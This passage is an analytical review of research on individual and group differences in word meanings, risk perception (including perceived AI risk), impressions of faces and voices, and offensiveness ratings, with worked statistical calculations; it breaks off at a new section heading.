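Here S is the number of clusters found among n people, f1 the number of clusters with one member and f2 the number with two. If 100 people form ten clusters, four with one member and two with two members, the estimate is about 14. A refined version of the formula gave roughly 5 to 50 variants per word, which the researchers summarise as at least ten to thirty for common nouns. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of clusters was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and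 have no feathers, but opinion was split on whether they are graceful.

A variant here is a shared pattern of answers rather than a definition, so two people in different clusters may still recognise the same birds as finches. The number of variants is a poor guide to how common each one is. The chance that two random people share a cluster ranged from about 14% to 70% across the animals, so only some words have one dominant variant.

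The estimated number of clusters depends on how much inconsistency the model allows. Marti and colleagues measured consistency within a single session, when people may remember their earlier choice. When Abercrombie and colleagues retested text raters after two weeks, the raters changed about a quarter of their answers. If judgements of animals are equally unstable over two weeks, some of the clusters would merge. But Marti and colleagues expect their count to be too low, because they used only ten items per domain and a fairly homogeneous group of participants.

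Their agreement figures can't be simple percentages of matching answers. They report that agreement between people averaged 50%, and was as low as 33% for some words, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share p of people choose the first of two options, two random people give the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%.

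An average similarity rating for "finch" therefore mixes several patterns. The clusters come from the answers alone, so identifying a person's pattern requires that person's own answers. Raters are unlikely to notice these differences themselves. When asked how many others would agree with them, they typically guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody shared.

### Whether translations mean the same thing

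Differences in meaning are easier to tie to groups when the groups speak different languages. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using word vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia instead of human ratings. For each word, they found the 100 nearest neighbours and checked whether the neighbours' translations were similarly close to the word's translation in the other language. In English, the nearest neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful" (similarity 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). In French, the similarities between "beau" and the translations of those words are only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The alignment score is the correlation between the two languages' sets of similarities, averaged over both directions of translation.

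Even within English, the average alignment between two different collections of text was only 0.53. By that standard, "dog" (0.37) and "sad" (0.32) align moderately well across languages, and "branch" (0.12) aligns poorly. Words for numbers, family members and periods of time aligned best, at 0.49 to 0.84. These words belong to tightly organised systems, such as counting in tens, that fix how each word relates to the others.

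Words aligned better between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures, as measured by 92 traits unrelated to language, even after the researchers accounted for geographical distance and shared linguistic ancestry. They found no relationship between a word's alignment and its concreteness, but Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones. Both studies found that meanings differ more between more distant cultures.

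An alignment score for a single word is only a rough guide to what people think the word means. Across 201 Dutch and English word pairs, the scores correlated at 0.33 with human judgements of how similar the translations were. The correlation was higher, at 0.60, for averages over whole domains such as animals.

Thompson and colleagues also report that English speakers rate "impressed" as clearly positive, but Italian speakers give its usual translation, "impressionato", a more negative rating. A model trained on both panels' ratings could wrongly represent this as a difference in temperament between Italian and English speakers. A better translation would fix the error, but lowering every Italian prediction would not, because the problem is specific to this pair of words.

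### What "risk" brings to mind

People who share a language can also associate different ideas with the word that a rating scale depends on. In *On the semantic representation of risk*, Wulff and Mata (2022) asked an age- and gender-balanced sample of 1,205 Germans to name five words that "risk" brought to mind, and then five more for each of those. They treated two associates of "risk" as related if people gave similar words in response to both, and used a network algorithm to group related associates.

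The algorithm found five components. Threat covers danger, fear and loss. Fortune covers money, profit, fun and general aspects of life such as health and children. The others are Activity (driving, smoking), Investment (shares, gambling) and Analysis (decisions, trade-offs). The same grouping appeared in existing Dutch and English association data, and the similarities correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between languages. How often people mentioned each component varied much more.

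| Component | German | Dutch | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 37.5% | 48.6% | 29.6% |
| Fortune | 30.4% | 15.6% | 37.9% |
| Activity | 16.2% | 23.1% | 8.2% |
| Investment | 10.5% | 10.4% | 14.8% |
| Analysis | 5.4% | 2.3% | 9.5% |

Threat was the largest component in German and Dutch, while Fortune was the largest in English. The Dutch and English answers came from volunteers in a separate project, so some of the difference may be due to who took part.

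Among the Germans, younger adults mentioned Threat and Fortune almost equally often, while older adults mentioned Threat much more. Women named more threats and fewer fortunes than men. Some words reflected people's circumstances. Older people more often thought of traffic and disease, and younger people of adventure and the stock exchange. Among the words women mentioned more than men, "pregnancy" had by far the largest difference.

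These groups share the same set of meanings but emphasise different ones. Two people who agree on the facts about skydiving might therefore rate its risk differently because one thinks first of accidents and the other of fun. Wulff and Mata found that people who associated risk with Fortune reported taking more risks and people who associated it with Threat reported taking fewer, but they did not test whether ratings of hazards differed in the same way. The effect was small. Together with age and gender, the five components explained about 5% of the variation in self-reported risk taking. This combination still predicted risk taking better than age and gender alone, so a person's associations with risk provided information that their demographic group did not.

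Asking "How likely is this to cause you serious harm?" would remove much of the ambiguity, but it would also exclude the hope of gain, which is part of what risk means to many people.

### The white male effect

The best-known group difference in risk perception is the white male effect. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite people across the United States and found that white men saw risks as smaller and more acceptable than everyone else did. White women rated risks much higher than white men did, but nonwhite women and men gave similar ratings. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) note that the effect appeared consistently across the survey's 25 environmental health risks.

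*Gender, race, and perceived risk*, which reports a later national survey, attributes most of the difference between white men and everyone else to about 30% of white men, who judged risks to be extremely low. If this 30% rated every hazard 40 points below everyone else and the other 70% of white men rated like the rest of the population, the average for white men would be 12 points lower. Subtracting 12 points from a model's predictions for all white men would correct the group's average, but the predictions would be 12 points too low for the majority and 28 points too high for the minority.

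### Competing explanations

Some early researchers suspected that women worried more than men about risks because they knew less about science. *Gender Differences in Risk Perception* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes an earlier review of 75 studies that found so little support for this idea that the reviewers discarded it. Gender gaps also appear among toxicologists and other scientists with comparable training. The same review found moderate support for the idea that women trust institutions less, and the strongest support for the idea that health and safety matter more to them.

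Flynn and colleagues proposed that power, status, alienation and trust explain the differences in perceived risk. In their survey, the white men who saw little risk were better educated, richer and more conservative than everyone else, and trusted authorities more. People who benefit less from a technology and have less control over it may reasonably see it as more dangerous. In a Swiss study that Hitchcock cites, gender no longer predicted how risky people considered gene technology once the analysis included trust and perceived benefits.

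Some groups may also report more danger because they live with more of it. Hitchcock describes a study that found the usual gender gap in ordinary neighbourhoods, while both men and women were more worried in places with landfills, noise and crime. But exposure does not explain every difference. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* found the white male effect even in "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi where everyone lives near industry. *Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk* compared Houston residents' perceived risk from air pollution with their exposure to it. Once the analysis included exposure and social background, the gap between Hispanic and white residents was no longer significant, but the gap between Black and white residents remained.

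The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues put more weight on values. They argue that people accept or dismiss evidence of danger according to whether it supports the kind of society they favour, a thesis they call cultural cognition. People with individualistic values tend to doubt that commerce and industry cause serious harm, while egalitarians, who already distrust industry as a source of inequality, readily believe it. In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues apply this thesis to the white male effect, arguing that white men with hierarchical and individualistic values dismiss risks when critics attack activities on which their status depends. In their survey of 1,800 people, the effects of gender and race depended on worldview in ways that fit this account. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* adds that in earlier studies, gender and race still predicted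 perceived risk after researchers accounted for feelings of vulnerability and distrust.

Experiments also support the thesis. When Kahan and colleagues gave people the same information about nanotechnology, those inclined to doubt environmental risks concluded that its benefits would outweigh its risks, while those inclined to believe in such risks concluded the opposite. In a national US sample, people who understood science better were no more worried about climate change on average, but they were more divided along cultural lines.

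The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg and the economists Gertrud Fremling and John Lott object that worldviews explain only a small fraction of the variation in perceived risk. This matters more for predicting individuals than for predicting group averages. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, whose theory Kahan adapted, thought his categories followed American political disputes too closely and were unfair to people who value hierarchy. Her objection matters for any attempt to use the categories outside the United States.

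If Kahan is right, the groups rank hazards differently, because the size of the gap depends on whose way of life a hazard calls into question. A fixed correction for white men would then work for pollution but fail for hazards without that political meaning. Race is also a poor proxy for whatever causes the difference. Braman and colleagues cite a study in which Taiwanese-American men rated health and technology risks as low as white men did.

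### Worry about everyday hazards in 121 countries

The World Risk Poll can show whether a gender gap is the same for every hazard. The polling company Gallup interviewed over 125,000 people in 121 countries for the 2021 edition. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Focus On* (2023) gives the shares of men and women who were very worried that each of seven things could seriously harm them.

| Source of harm | Men | Women | Difference (points) |
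|---|---|---|---|
| Road accidents | 34% | 40% | +6 |
| Severe weather | 31% | 38% | +7 |
| Violent crime | 28% | 35% | +7 |
| Mental health | 21% | 28% | +7 |
| Food | 20% | 23% | +3 |
| Work | 19% | 18% | −1 |
| Drinking water | 16% | 20% | +4 |

Men and women differ mostly in their overall level of worry. The two columns correlate at 0.96, and adding 5 points to each of the men's figures brings six of the seven within 2 points of the women's. The seventh, work, would be 6 points too high. Men also reported more personal experience of harm at work, by 3 points. But men and women reported equal personal experience of serious harm from violent crime, so experience can't explain the gap in worry about it.

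The way a question is asked affects the differences found between men and women. When the interviewers asked people to name the greatest risk to their safety in their own words, 16% of men and 11% of women named road accidents, although women were more worried about roads when asked directly. Women most often named crime and violence (13%). Because people had to choose one risk, the open question showed a difference in ranking that the separate worry questions barely captured. Men and women did not differ on climate change, which 41% of each called a very serious threat to their country.

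Gender gaps also vary between countries. Hitchcock cites studies that found the American pattern in France and Romania but very few gender differences in Bulgaria. In Japan, men felt about as vulnerable as American women. Differences between countries can also be much larger than those between men and women. *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* measured how people in Germany and Greece felt about the risk from radio-frequency fields, such as those from mobile phones. With the other factors in the analysis set aside, country accounted for about 26% of the variation and gender for about 2%. Greek ratings were higher, but a comparison of one hazard can't show whether Greeks rate risks higher in general or rank this one higher relative to others. Translation or different habits of using a scale may also account for some of the gap.

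Proietti Mercuri, Krieger and Almeida, in *Exploring Word Embedding in Modeling Risk Perception*, tried to adapt a model of US risk ratings to Europe without new raters, by adding the vector for "EU" to the vector of every hazard. In a linear model, this can change only the level. If w is the list of weights, z a hazard's vector and e the added vector, then

w·(z + e) = w·z + w·e

The last term is the same for every hazard, so the ranking doesn't change. The researchers also had only American ratings to test against, so they couldn't check whether the adapted predictions resemble European opinion.

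### Risk from AI

AI is a recent addition to risk surveys, and group differences in how people judge it only partly resemble those for older technologies. In the World Risk Poll, 42% of men and 36% of women expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years, while 27% of men and 29% of women expected it mostly to harm them. Women were also 4 percentage points more likely to have no opinion. A model trained only on the share of people who expect harm would miss most of the difference between men and women.

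Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from an opt-in panel (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). Participants rated how far the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87 on a scale up to 10, according to NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men, study reveals*. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reports that women were "about 11% more likely" to see the risks as greater, but the 11% is the difference between the two mean scores, about half a point. Both means are below the middle of the scale.

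The researchers attribute the gap to women's greater aversion to risk and greater exposure to economic harm from AI. They measured risk aversion by offering a choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing, and used education and occupation as indicators of exposure. In an experiment, participants then read about a company adopting generative AI, and the researchers varied the probability that its workforce would benefit overall. Women and men responded alike when the benefit was guaranteed, but women's support fell more sharply as the benefit became less certain.

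A single correction for gender would therefore be wrong for some descriptions of AI even if it were right on average. A model needs a measure of how uncertain the outcome is, with separate weights for women and men. The responses date from November 2023, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Perceived risk varies with age and politics as well as gender. Katz, Abdelgawad and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Shaping Perceptions of AI Tools*, found that age was closely linked to the risks and benefits that 500 US adults saw in AI at work. The white men who saw little environmental risk in the 1994 survey were more conservative than other people, but *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI that makes medical diagnoses. A correction for conservatism learned from ratings of pollution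 and chemicals would therefore shift predictions for these uses of AI in the wrong direction.

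## How people differ in their impressions of faces and voices

Country accounts for far less of the variation in first impressions of faces than in how Germans and Greeks felt about radio-frequency fields, where it accounted for about a quarter. Most disagreement about how trustworthy a stranger looks is among people from the same country, and averaging a panel's ratings hides most of it.

### Regions agree while individuals do not

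Jones, DeBruine and colleagues (2021), in *To which world regions does the valence–dominance model of social perception apply?*, collected ratings of 120 faces through a worldwide network of psychology laboratories. Todorov, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Face evaluation*, averaged the trustworthiness ratings within each of 11 world regions and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.96 between the regional averages. Averages also change little over time. When two samples of people rated the same faces more than ten years apart, their averages correlated at 0.88.

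Todorov and colleagues report that facial features account for less than 10% of the meaningful variance in individual trustworthiness ratings. They define meaningful variance as everything except random error, so it includes how high or low each rater tends to score faces in general and each rater's personal view of particular faces.

A breakdown of the ratings shows how these seemingly conflicting findings can both be true. Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021), in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, analysed about 2.6 million ratings that Jones and colleagues had collected from 11,481 people in 45 countries. Each person rated all 120 faces on one of 13 traits, using a seven-point scale, and then rated them all again. The second round allowed the researchers to separate personal taste from error.

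| Part | Share of variance, averaged over 13 traits |
|---|---|
| Rater (general level) | 29.1% |
| Rater-by-face (personal taste) | 15.6% |
| Face | 10.0% |
| Country and region (general level) | 2.1% |
| Country-by-face and region-by-face | 1.1% |
| Error (the remainder) | 42.1% |

From these shares we can estimate how closely two people in different regions would agree if each rated the faces once. General levels drop out of a correlation, which leaves

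10.0 / (10.0 + 1.1 + 15.6 + 42.1) = 0.15

The averages of two regions agree much better. Each region had about 80 raters per trait, and each of them rated every face twice, so averaging divides personal taste by 80 and error by 160:

10.0 / (10.0 + 1.1 + 15.6/80 + 42.1/160) = 0.87

The result is within the range that Todorov and colleagues found for trustworthiness, although the shares are averages over all 13 traits. If 80 people on each of two continents rated how trustworthy faces look, the two groups' average ratings would agree closely, even though any two people from different continents would barely agree.

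Regional differences are small, but averaging ratings within a region does not remove them, because that region's raters share them. Even with unlimited raters, the correlation in this calculation would rise only to 0.90. Individual pairs of regions can differ more. The lowest correlation Todorov and colleagues found was 0.71, which means that one region's averages explain about half the variance in the other's. Part of that difference may be noise, since the smallest regional group had only about 26 raters per trait.

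### How firm the regional result is

To look for larger cultural differences, Hester and colleagues grouped raters by language instead of country. They also analysed the faces of each ethnic group and sex separately, in case stereotypes about particular groups varied between cultures. Culture's share of the variation in ratings remained small each time.

Before analysing a second data set, they predicted that country and region would account for no more than 8% of the variance. In that data set, 7,007 people in 41 countries each rated four faces, half of them digitally edited to show tears. Country and region accounted for 4.4% of the variance, and the rater's general level for 28.9%, almost the same as before.

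The samples limit what this result can show about culture. The average age in the main data set was under 23, most participants were women, and few came from Africa or Asia. Students from different countries may resemble each other more than older people from those countries do. All the faces had neutral expressions. Differences between urban and rural people, or between liberals and conservatives, would count as individual differences in this analysis.

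### Why age and masculinity differ from trustworthiness and dominance

People agree much more about some qualities of a face than about others. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024) found that the shared part of the variance was larger for judgements people can make directly from a face, such as masculinity, while the personal part was larger for more complex judgements, such as trustworthiness. Albohn and colleagues reported early figures from this line of research in 2022. When 99 people judged 120 neutral faces, the faces accounted for about 60% of the reliable variance in ratings of masculinity and femininity, but for less than 4% in ratings of trustworthiness.

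The student raters in Kramer and colleagues' retest study followed the same pattern. On masculinity, they agreed with each other almost as well as with their own earlier ratings, but on dominance they agreed with each other much less well. The next table divides stable taste into shared and personal parts, ignoring how high or low each rater's scores run overall. The familiar faces belonged to international celebrities, and the unfamiliar ones to people who were famous only in their own countries.

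| Judgement | Shared part, unfamiliar faces | Shared part, familiar faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 82% | 87% |
| Masculine or feminine | 79% | 86% |
| Attractiveness | 69% | 58% |
| Trustworthiness | 59% | 45% |
| Dominance | 45% | 56% |
| Resemblance to the rater's own parent | 18% | 20% |

With only ten raters per judgement, the differences among the middle three rows are unreliable. The gap between these rows and the top two is much clearer.

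People judge age and masculinity from visible signs, such as wrinkles or the shape of the jaw, which they read in much the same way. No single sign shows trustworthiness, so raters combine several cues. Models of average ratings suggest that a neutral face looks more trustworthy if it slightly resembles a happy expression and less trustworthy if it resembles an angry one. Feminine and baby-faced features also raise the average trustworthiness rating. But individuals can weigh these cues differently, and a face that one person finds trustworthy may look gullible to another.

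Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) found a similar division in about 700,000 ratings of some 3,000 images. Judgements of character depended more on the rater than judgements of appearance did. The rater also mattered more when the trait was ambiguous, such as "creative", or the face showed a less extreme emotion.

The choice of faces exaggerates the difference in agreement between masculinity and trustworthiness. Raters agree strongly on masculinity when a set mixes men and women, because nearly everyone rates the men higher. They would agree less if the set included only men. Using only neutral expressions removes one of the main cues on which raters agree about trustworthiness. This probably helps explain why the shared part was 59% in Kramer and colleagues' study, which included smiling faces, and much smaller in Albohn and colleagues' early data.

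The share of variance attributed to the face also depends on whether the total includes differences in how high or low each rater scores faces in general. In Hester and colleagues' data, the face accounts for 17% of the variance other than error when these differences are included, and 35% when they are left out. The figure of less than 10% for trustworthiness includes them, so it is a poor guide to how often two people would disagree about which of two faces looks more trustworthy.

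### Voices

Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, tested whether the pattern extends to voices. In two experiments, nearly 1,000 people each rated either voices or faces on one of eight characteristics, rating every item twice. About 30 people judged each characteristic.

In the first experiment, German speakers heard 84 people say "Guten Morgen" or saw 84 photographs. For gender, age and health, the shared part of the ratings was larger than the personal part. For trustworthiness, friendliness and competence, the two parts were about equal. A listener's impression that a voice is trustworthy therefore reflects both qualities that other listeners notice and the listener's own preference.

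The second experiment used short video interviews with 72 minor celebrities from Canada and Australia. British raters either heard only the audio or watched the video on mute. Under these matched conditions, the balance of shared and personal taste was similar for voices and faces. Voice ratings contained more error, as people were less consistent when they rated the same voice again than when they rated the same face again.

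The speakers in the first experiment were in their 20s to 60s, while the celebrities appeared to be between 20 and 40. With the celebrities' narrower age range, the shared part of age ratings was smaller for both voices and faces, and for voices it no longer clearly exceeded the personal part. Agreement about age therefore depends on how much the people being judged differ in age, even though age has visible and audible signs.

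### Building a model of one person's impressions

An average model of trustworthiness contains only the features that most raters use in the same way. *Supporting Information for Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov) describes a method for recovering each person's own standard from only a few hundred of their judgements.

The researchers first generate the faces, starting from 2,484 photographs of neutral faces. They find the numbers from which StyleGAN2, the face-generating network that Peterson and colleagues used, can reproduce each photograph. To produce a new face, they average the numbers for several randomly chosen faces and add a little random noise. They use neutral photographs because the network learned from online portraits and tends to produce smiles, which would bias the result. For later experiments,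 they retrained the network on 47,724 neutral faces so that they could generate neutral faces directly.

One person then sorts at least 300 of these faces into three piles, such as "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "neither". The researchers average the numbers in each pile. If A is the average of the trustworthy pile, B that of the untrustworthy pile and N that of the "neither" pile, the person's model is the difference A − B. It is a direction in the space of faces, like the weights of a regression, but it comes from one person's choices. To see what it represents, the researchers generate

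face = N + C × (A − B)

where C sets the strength of the change. Suppose that two numbers were enough to describe a face, and that one person's averages were A = (5, 2), B = (3, 3) and N = (4, 2). The direction would be (2, −1). With C = 1, the formula gives (6, 1), a face that this person should find more trustworthy than N. With C = −1, it gives (2, 3), which should look less trustworthy. The "neither" pile provides a starting point that is also personal, since people differ in which faces they find neutral.

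To find out how many judgements the method needs, the researchers had people sort 1,000 faces and rebuilt each model after every hundred. The generated images changed little after 300 to 400 faces, but the direction A − B kept moving closer to its final value throughout. The images settle sooner because each includes the stable average N. Three hundred judgements are therefore enough to picture someone's standard, but more would improve the estimate of the direction.

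### Whether a person's own model predicts that person better

Models of different people's standards can differ only because people sort faces inconsistently. In a pilot study with ten usable participants, the faces generated for different people correlated at about 0.53 for trustworthiness and 0.83 for masculinity. But people repeated their own trustworthiness judgements less consistently than their masculinity judgements (0.42 against 0.69 in a later experiment). In most of the later experiments, participants with less repeatable answers had models less like everyone else's, which suggests that noise produced some of the apparent differences between people.

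A better test is whether a model works best for the person it came from. Albohn and colleagues had each participant rate faces generated from their own model and from other participants' models, at several values of C. A participant's ratings should rise with C if the model has captured their standard, and should rise faster for their own model than for someone else's if that standard is personal.

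| Judgement | Rise per unit of C, own model | Rise per unit of C, others' models | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.21 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attractiveness | 0.45 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Age | 0.48 | 0.43 | No |
| Masculinity | 0.55 | 0.55 | No |

Other people's models of familiarity were useless, which is expected if different people find different faces familiar. For attractiveness, other people's models worked about 60% as well as the rater's own. For age and masculinity, there was no reliable difference between the rater's own model and other people's, so an average model would work nearly as well. The groups were small, with 19 to 34 raters per judgement, but an experiment with the retrained network gave the same pattern. A rater's own model did better for attractiveness (1.09 against 0.81, in larger steps) but not for masculinity.

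Todorov and colleagues write that a person's own model also better predicts that person's judgements of trustworthiness. The table's comparisons support this conclusion for attractiveness and familiarity, but do not include trustworthiness.

Another experiment suggests that people may disagree about trustworthiness partly because they imagine different situations. Participants built models of faces they would trust to fix their car, watch their child or invest their money, and 221 people rated faces generated from these models. Faces from the childcare models gained 0.58 points of trust with a child per unit of C, while faces from the car-repair models lost 0.39. If one rater imagines a mechanic and another a babysitter, they can give opposite answers to the same question without differing in taste. Asking about a particular situation would remove that source of disagreement, but some would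 remain because individuals' models also differed within each situation, most of all for car repair.

Asking people to set their own taste aside has a smaller effect. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 men's faces, and told half of them to judge how attractive other people would find each face. This instruction reduced the personal part of stable taste from 36% to 27%. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, so the instruction barely changed how the faces ranked on average.

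### Whether two dimensions describe impressions everywhere

Region may still affect how impressions of different traits correlate. In 2008 Oosterhof and Todorov proposed that most impressions of faces combine two dimensions, valence (how positive or approachable a face seems) and dominance (how capable of causing harm it seems). *A data-driven study of Chinese participants' social judgments of Chinese faces* explains that the dimensions come from principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted combination of traits that accounts for the most variation between faces, and then the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation.

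Jones and colleagues designed their project to test this account. The two dimensions appeared across the world's regions with the original analysis method, but the account held much less well with a method that allowed the dimensions to correlate. The disagreement is therefore partly about statistics, because requiring uncorrelated dimensions can hide regional differences in how the dimensions relate to each other. The choice of photographs also matters, since some studies find a third dimension, youthful attractiveness, mainly when the faces vary more in age (Sutherland et al., 2019).

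Valence is less disputed than how dominance relates to the other traits. Todorov and colleagues found that, in every region, average trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.96 with the main dimension of the other 12 traits.

As Hester and colleagues point out, regions can therefore differ in how impressions of different traits relate to each other, even though region explains little of the variance in any single trait. Suppose two regions' average ratings correlate at 0.9 for trustworthiness and 0.9 for dominance. If the two traits are unrelated in one region, their correlation in the other could be anywhere from −0.78 to +0.78. A company could use one region's ratings of each trait in the other region with fairly small errors and still be wrong about whether dominant faces there look trustworthy.

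### Where individual differences come from

Twin studies suggest that impressions differ mainly because of personal experience. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if genes strongly shaped impressions, identical twins would agree much more closely than fraternal twins. If the home mattered most, both kinds of twins would agree closely. Hester and colleagues cite a 2020 twin study of impressions of trustworthiness, attractiveness and dominance, in which genes explained little compared with personal environment. Todorov and colleagues attribute most of the differences to experiences that even siblings do not share. Twin studies can overstate the role of personal experience, because random error also makes twins' ratings differ and is easily mistaken for an effect of experience.

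People's impressions of a face may differ partly because it resembles someone they know. Someone whose kind teacher had a long, narrow face may trust similar faces, while a sibling who had a different teacher may not. Impressions may also depend on how typical the face is among those the rater usually sees. Todorov and colleagues regard these explanations as informed guesses and think that some individual differences may be impossible to trace to any cause.

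If experience matters this much, a rater's region is a weak substitute for their own answers. The shares from Hester and colleagues' main data set give a rough comparison of how much each could add to a prediction.

| What the model takes into account | Most variance it could explain |
|---|---|
| The face | 10.0% |
| The face and the rater's country and region | 13.2% |
| The face and the rater's general level | 41.2% |
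| The face, the rater's general level and the rater's stable view of each face | 57.9% |

Real models would fall short of these upper limits. The largest gain comes from the rater's general level, which a model can estimate from a few of that person's ratings. This would bring predictions closer to the person's answers but would not change which faces the model predicts the person will trust. To change that, the model must learn the person's taste, which requires many more answers and could add up to another 16.7 percentage points. Dividing raters by region adds at most 3.2 points to what the face alone explains, so modelling individuals can capture far more of the variation in impressions of faces.

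## How groups differ in rating offensive text, unsafe content and AI answers

As with impressions of faces, country explains only a small part of why people disagree when they rate offensive text, unsafe content and AI answers. But comments and AI outputs often concern particular social groups, so a rater's identity and beliefs can matter a great deal for some items and hardly at all for others.

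### Offensive comments in 21 countries

For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 English items, mostly social media comments, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The full set contained 4,554 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each one.

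On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings were highest in the Arab region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest, at 0.80, in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere", meaning China and culturally related countries. Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and regional differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status.

The largest gap, 0.39 points, is about 0.3 standard deviations. As in the earlier example, a gap this size could reverse a majority decision but would reveal little about any one person. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%.

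The gaps between countries were larger than those between regions. Average ratings were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, and below 0.6 in China. Recruitment may explain some of the difference, since more than two thirds of the Chinese raters were aged 30 to 50, compared with fewer than half in every other country.

Half of the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own. The definition weakened the regional differences somewhat (the test statistic was 15.2 with it and 19.0 without) but did not remove them. Different ideas of what "offensive" means therefore seem to explain only part of the gap.

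All raters said they were fluent in English, so raters from different countries may be more alike than those countries' populations are. Even so, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. English is the main language in several countries in the regions with the higher figure, so the answer may partly reflect people's willingness to admit confusion. The researchers dropped these answers, which removed a slightly larger share of judgements from some groups than from others.

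### Whether regions disagree about particular comments

In a second paper on the same data, *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) looked for comments that divide the regions. For example, majorities in four of the eight regions found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in the other four did not. The researchers took each region's majority label for a comment and calculated the standard deviation of the eight labels. It averaged 0.47 for comments that mention a gender, sexual orientation or religion, 0.41 for a general sample of contested comments, and 0.31 for comments that express moral sentiments.

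These figures show that people disagree most about comments on social groups, but they are weak evidence that opinion differs between regions. If a comment divided people evenly in every region, the majority vote of three raters in each region would be as random as a coin toss. With "offensive" counted as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the votes of eight regions would then have an average standard deviation of about 0.46, almost the same as the observed 0.47. To find out which comments divide regions, researchers would need many more raters per region for each comment.

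### Moral values compared with region

The raters also completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns, including Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation). Within a country, people who scored one point higher on the five-point Care scale rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on average. The difference for Purity was 0.05 points. Two people from the same country who differ by two points on Care would therefore differ on average by about 0.28 points in their offensiveness ratings, nearly three quarters of the largest gap between regions.

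Davani and colleagues also tested whether ratings differ between regions because people there hold different moral values. Two of these values, Care and Purity, each accounted for a statistically significant part of the regional effect, but only an estimated 0.034 and 0.007 points. Moral values therefore seem to explain little of the regional gaps, even though they help explain why individuals' ratings differ.

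The 2024 paper compares region and moral values in another way. The researchers sorted raters into six clusters with similar moral profiles and calculated, for each cluster and region,

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between its members and outsiders

An index above 1 means that a group's members agree with each other more than with other people. The regions scored from 1.00 to 1.36 and the moral clusters from 0.75 to 1.46. One moral cluster was more cohesive than any region, but sorting people by moral values did not reliably produce groups whose members agreed. Even in the most cohesive cluster, agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

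Xu and Jurgens summarise this research as showing that moral values influence judgements of offence more than geography does. The comparison of individuals supports that conclusion better than the comparison of clusters.

### Race, age and gender in the United States

Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked separate panels of Americans to do several labelling tasks. Each panel matched the US population in sex, age and race. In the resulting POPQUORN dataset, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, and 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails on a similar scale. The differences below come from regressions that include gender, age, race and education together.

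| Comparison | Offensiveness of comments | Politeness of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, compared with White | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Hispanic raters, compared with White | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Aged 60 to 64, compared with 25 to 29 | +0.49 | −0.04 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Graduate degree, compared with high school | +0.05 | −0.14 |

Offensiveness ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between people with different levels of education. On politeness, women gave slightly lower ratings than men, and people with a degree gave clearly lower ratings than people without one. Group differences on one task are therefore a poor guide to group differences on another, even when the tasks are related.

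Black raters rated comments as more offensive and emails as more polite than White raters did. General severity can't explain both differences, because harsher raters would rate emails as less polite. Pei and Jurgens interpret the differences as valid cultural judgements, but a habit of choosing higher numbers on both scales would produce the same pattern.

The regressions account for differences between items but not between individual raters. They treat 50 ratings from one person as if they came from 50 people, which makes group differences look more certain than they are. With 262 people in 10 age groups, a typical group has about 26 members, so a few unusual people can shift its average. The age results are indeed uneven. Compared with raters aged 18 to 25, those in their late fifties gave the same ratings, those aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 higher, and those over 65 rated them only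 0.12 higher.

### Beliefs about race and free speech

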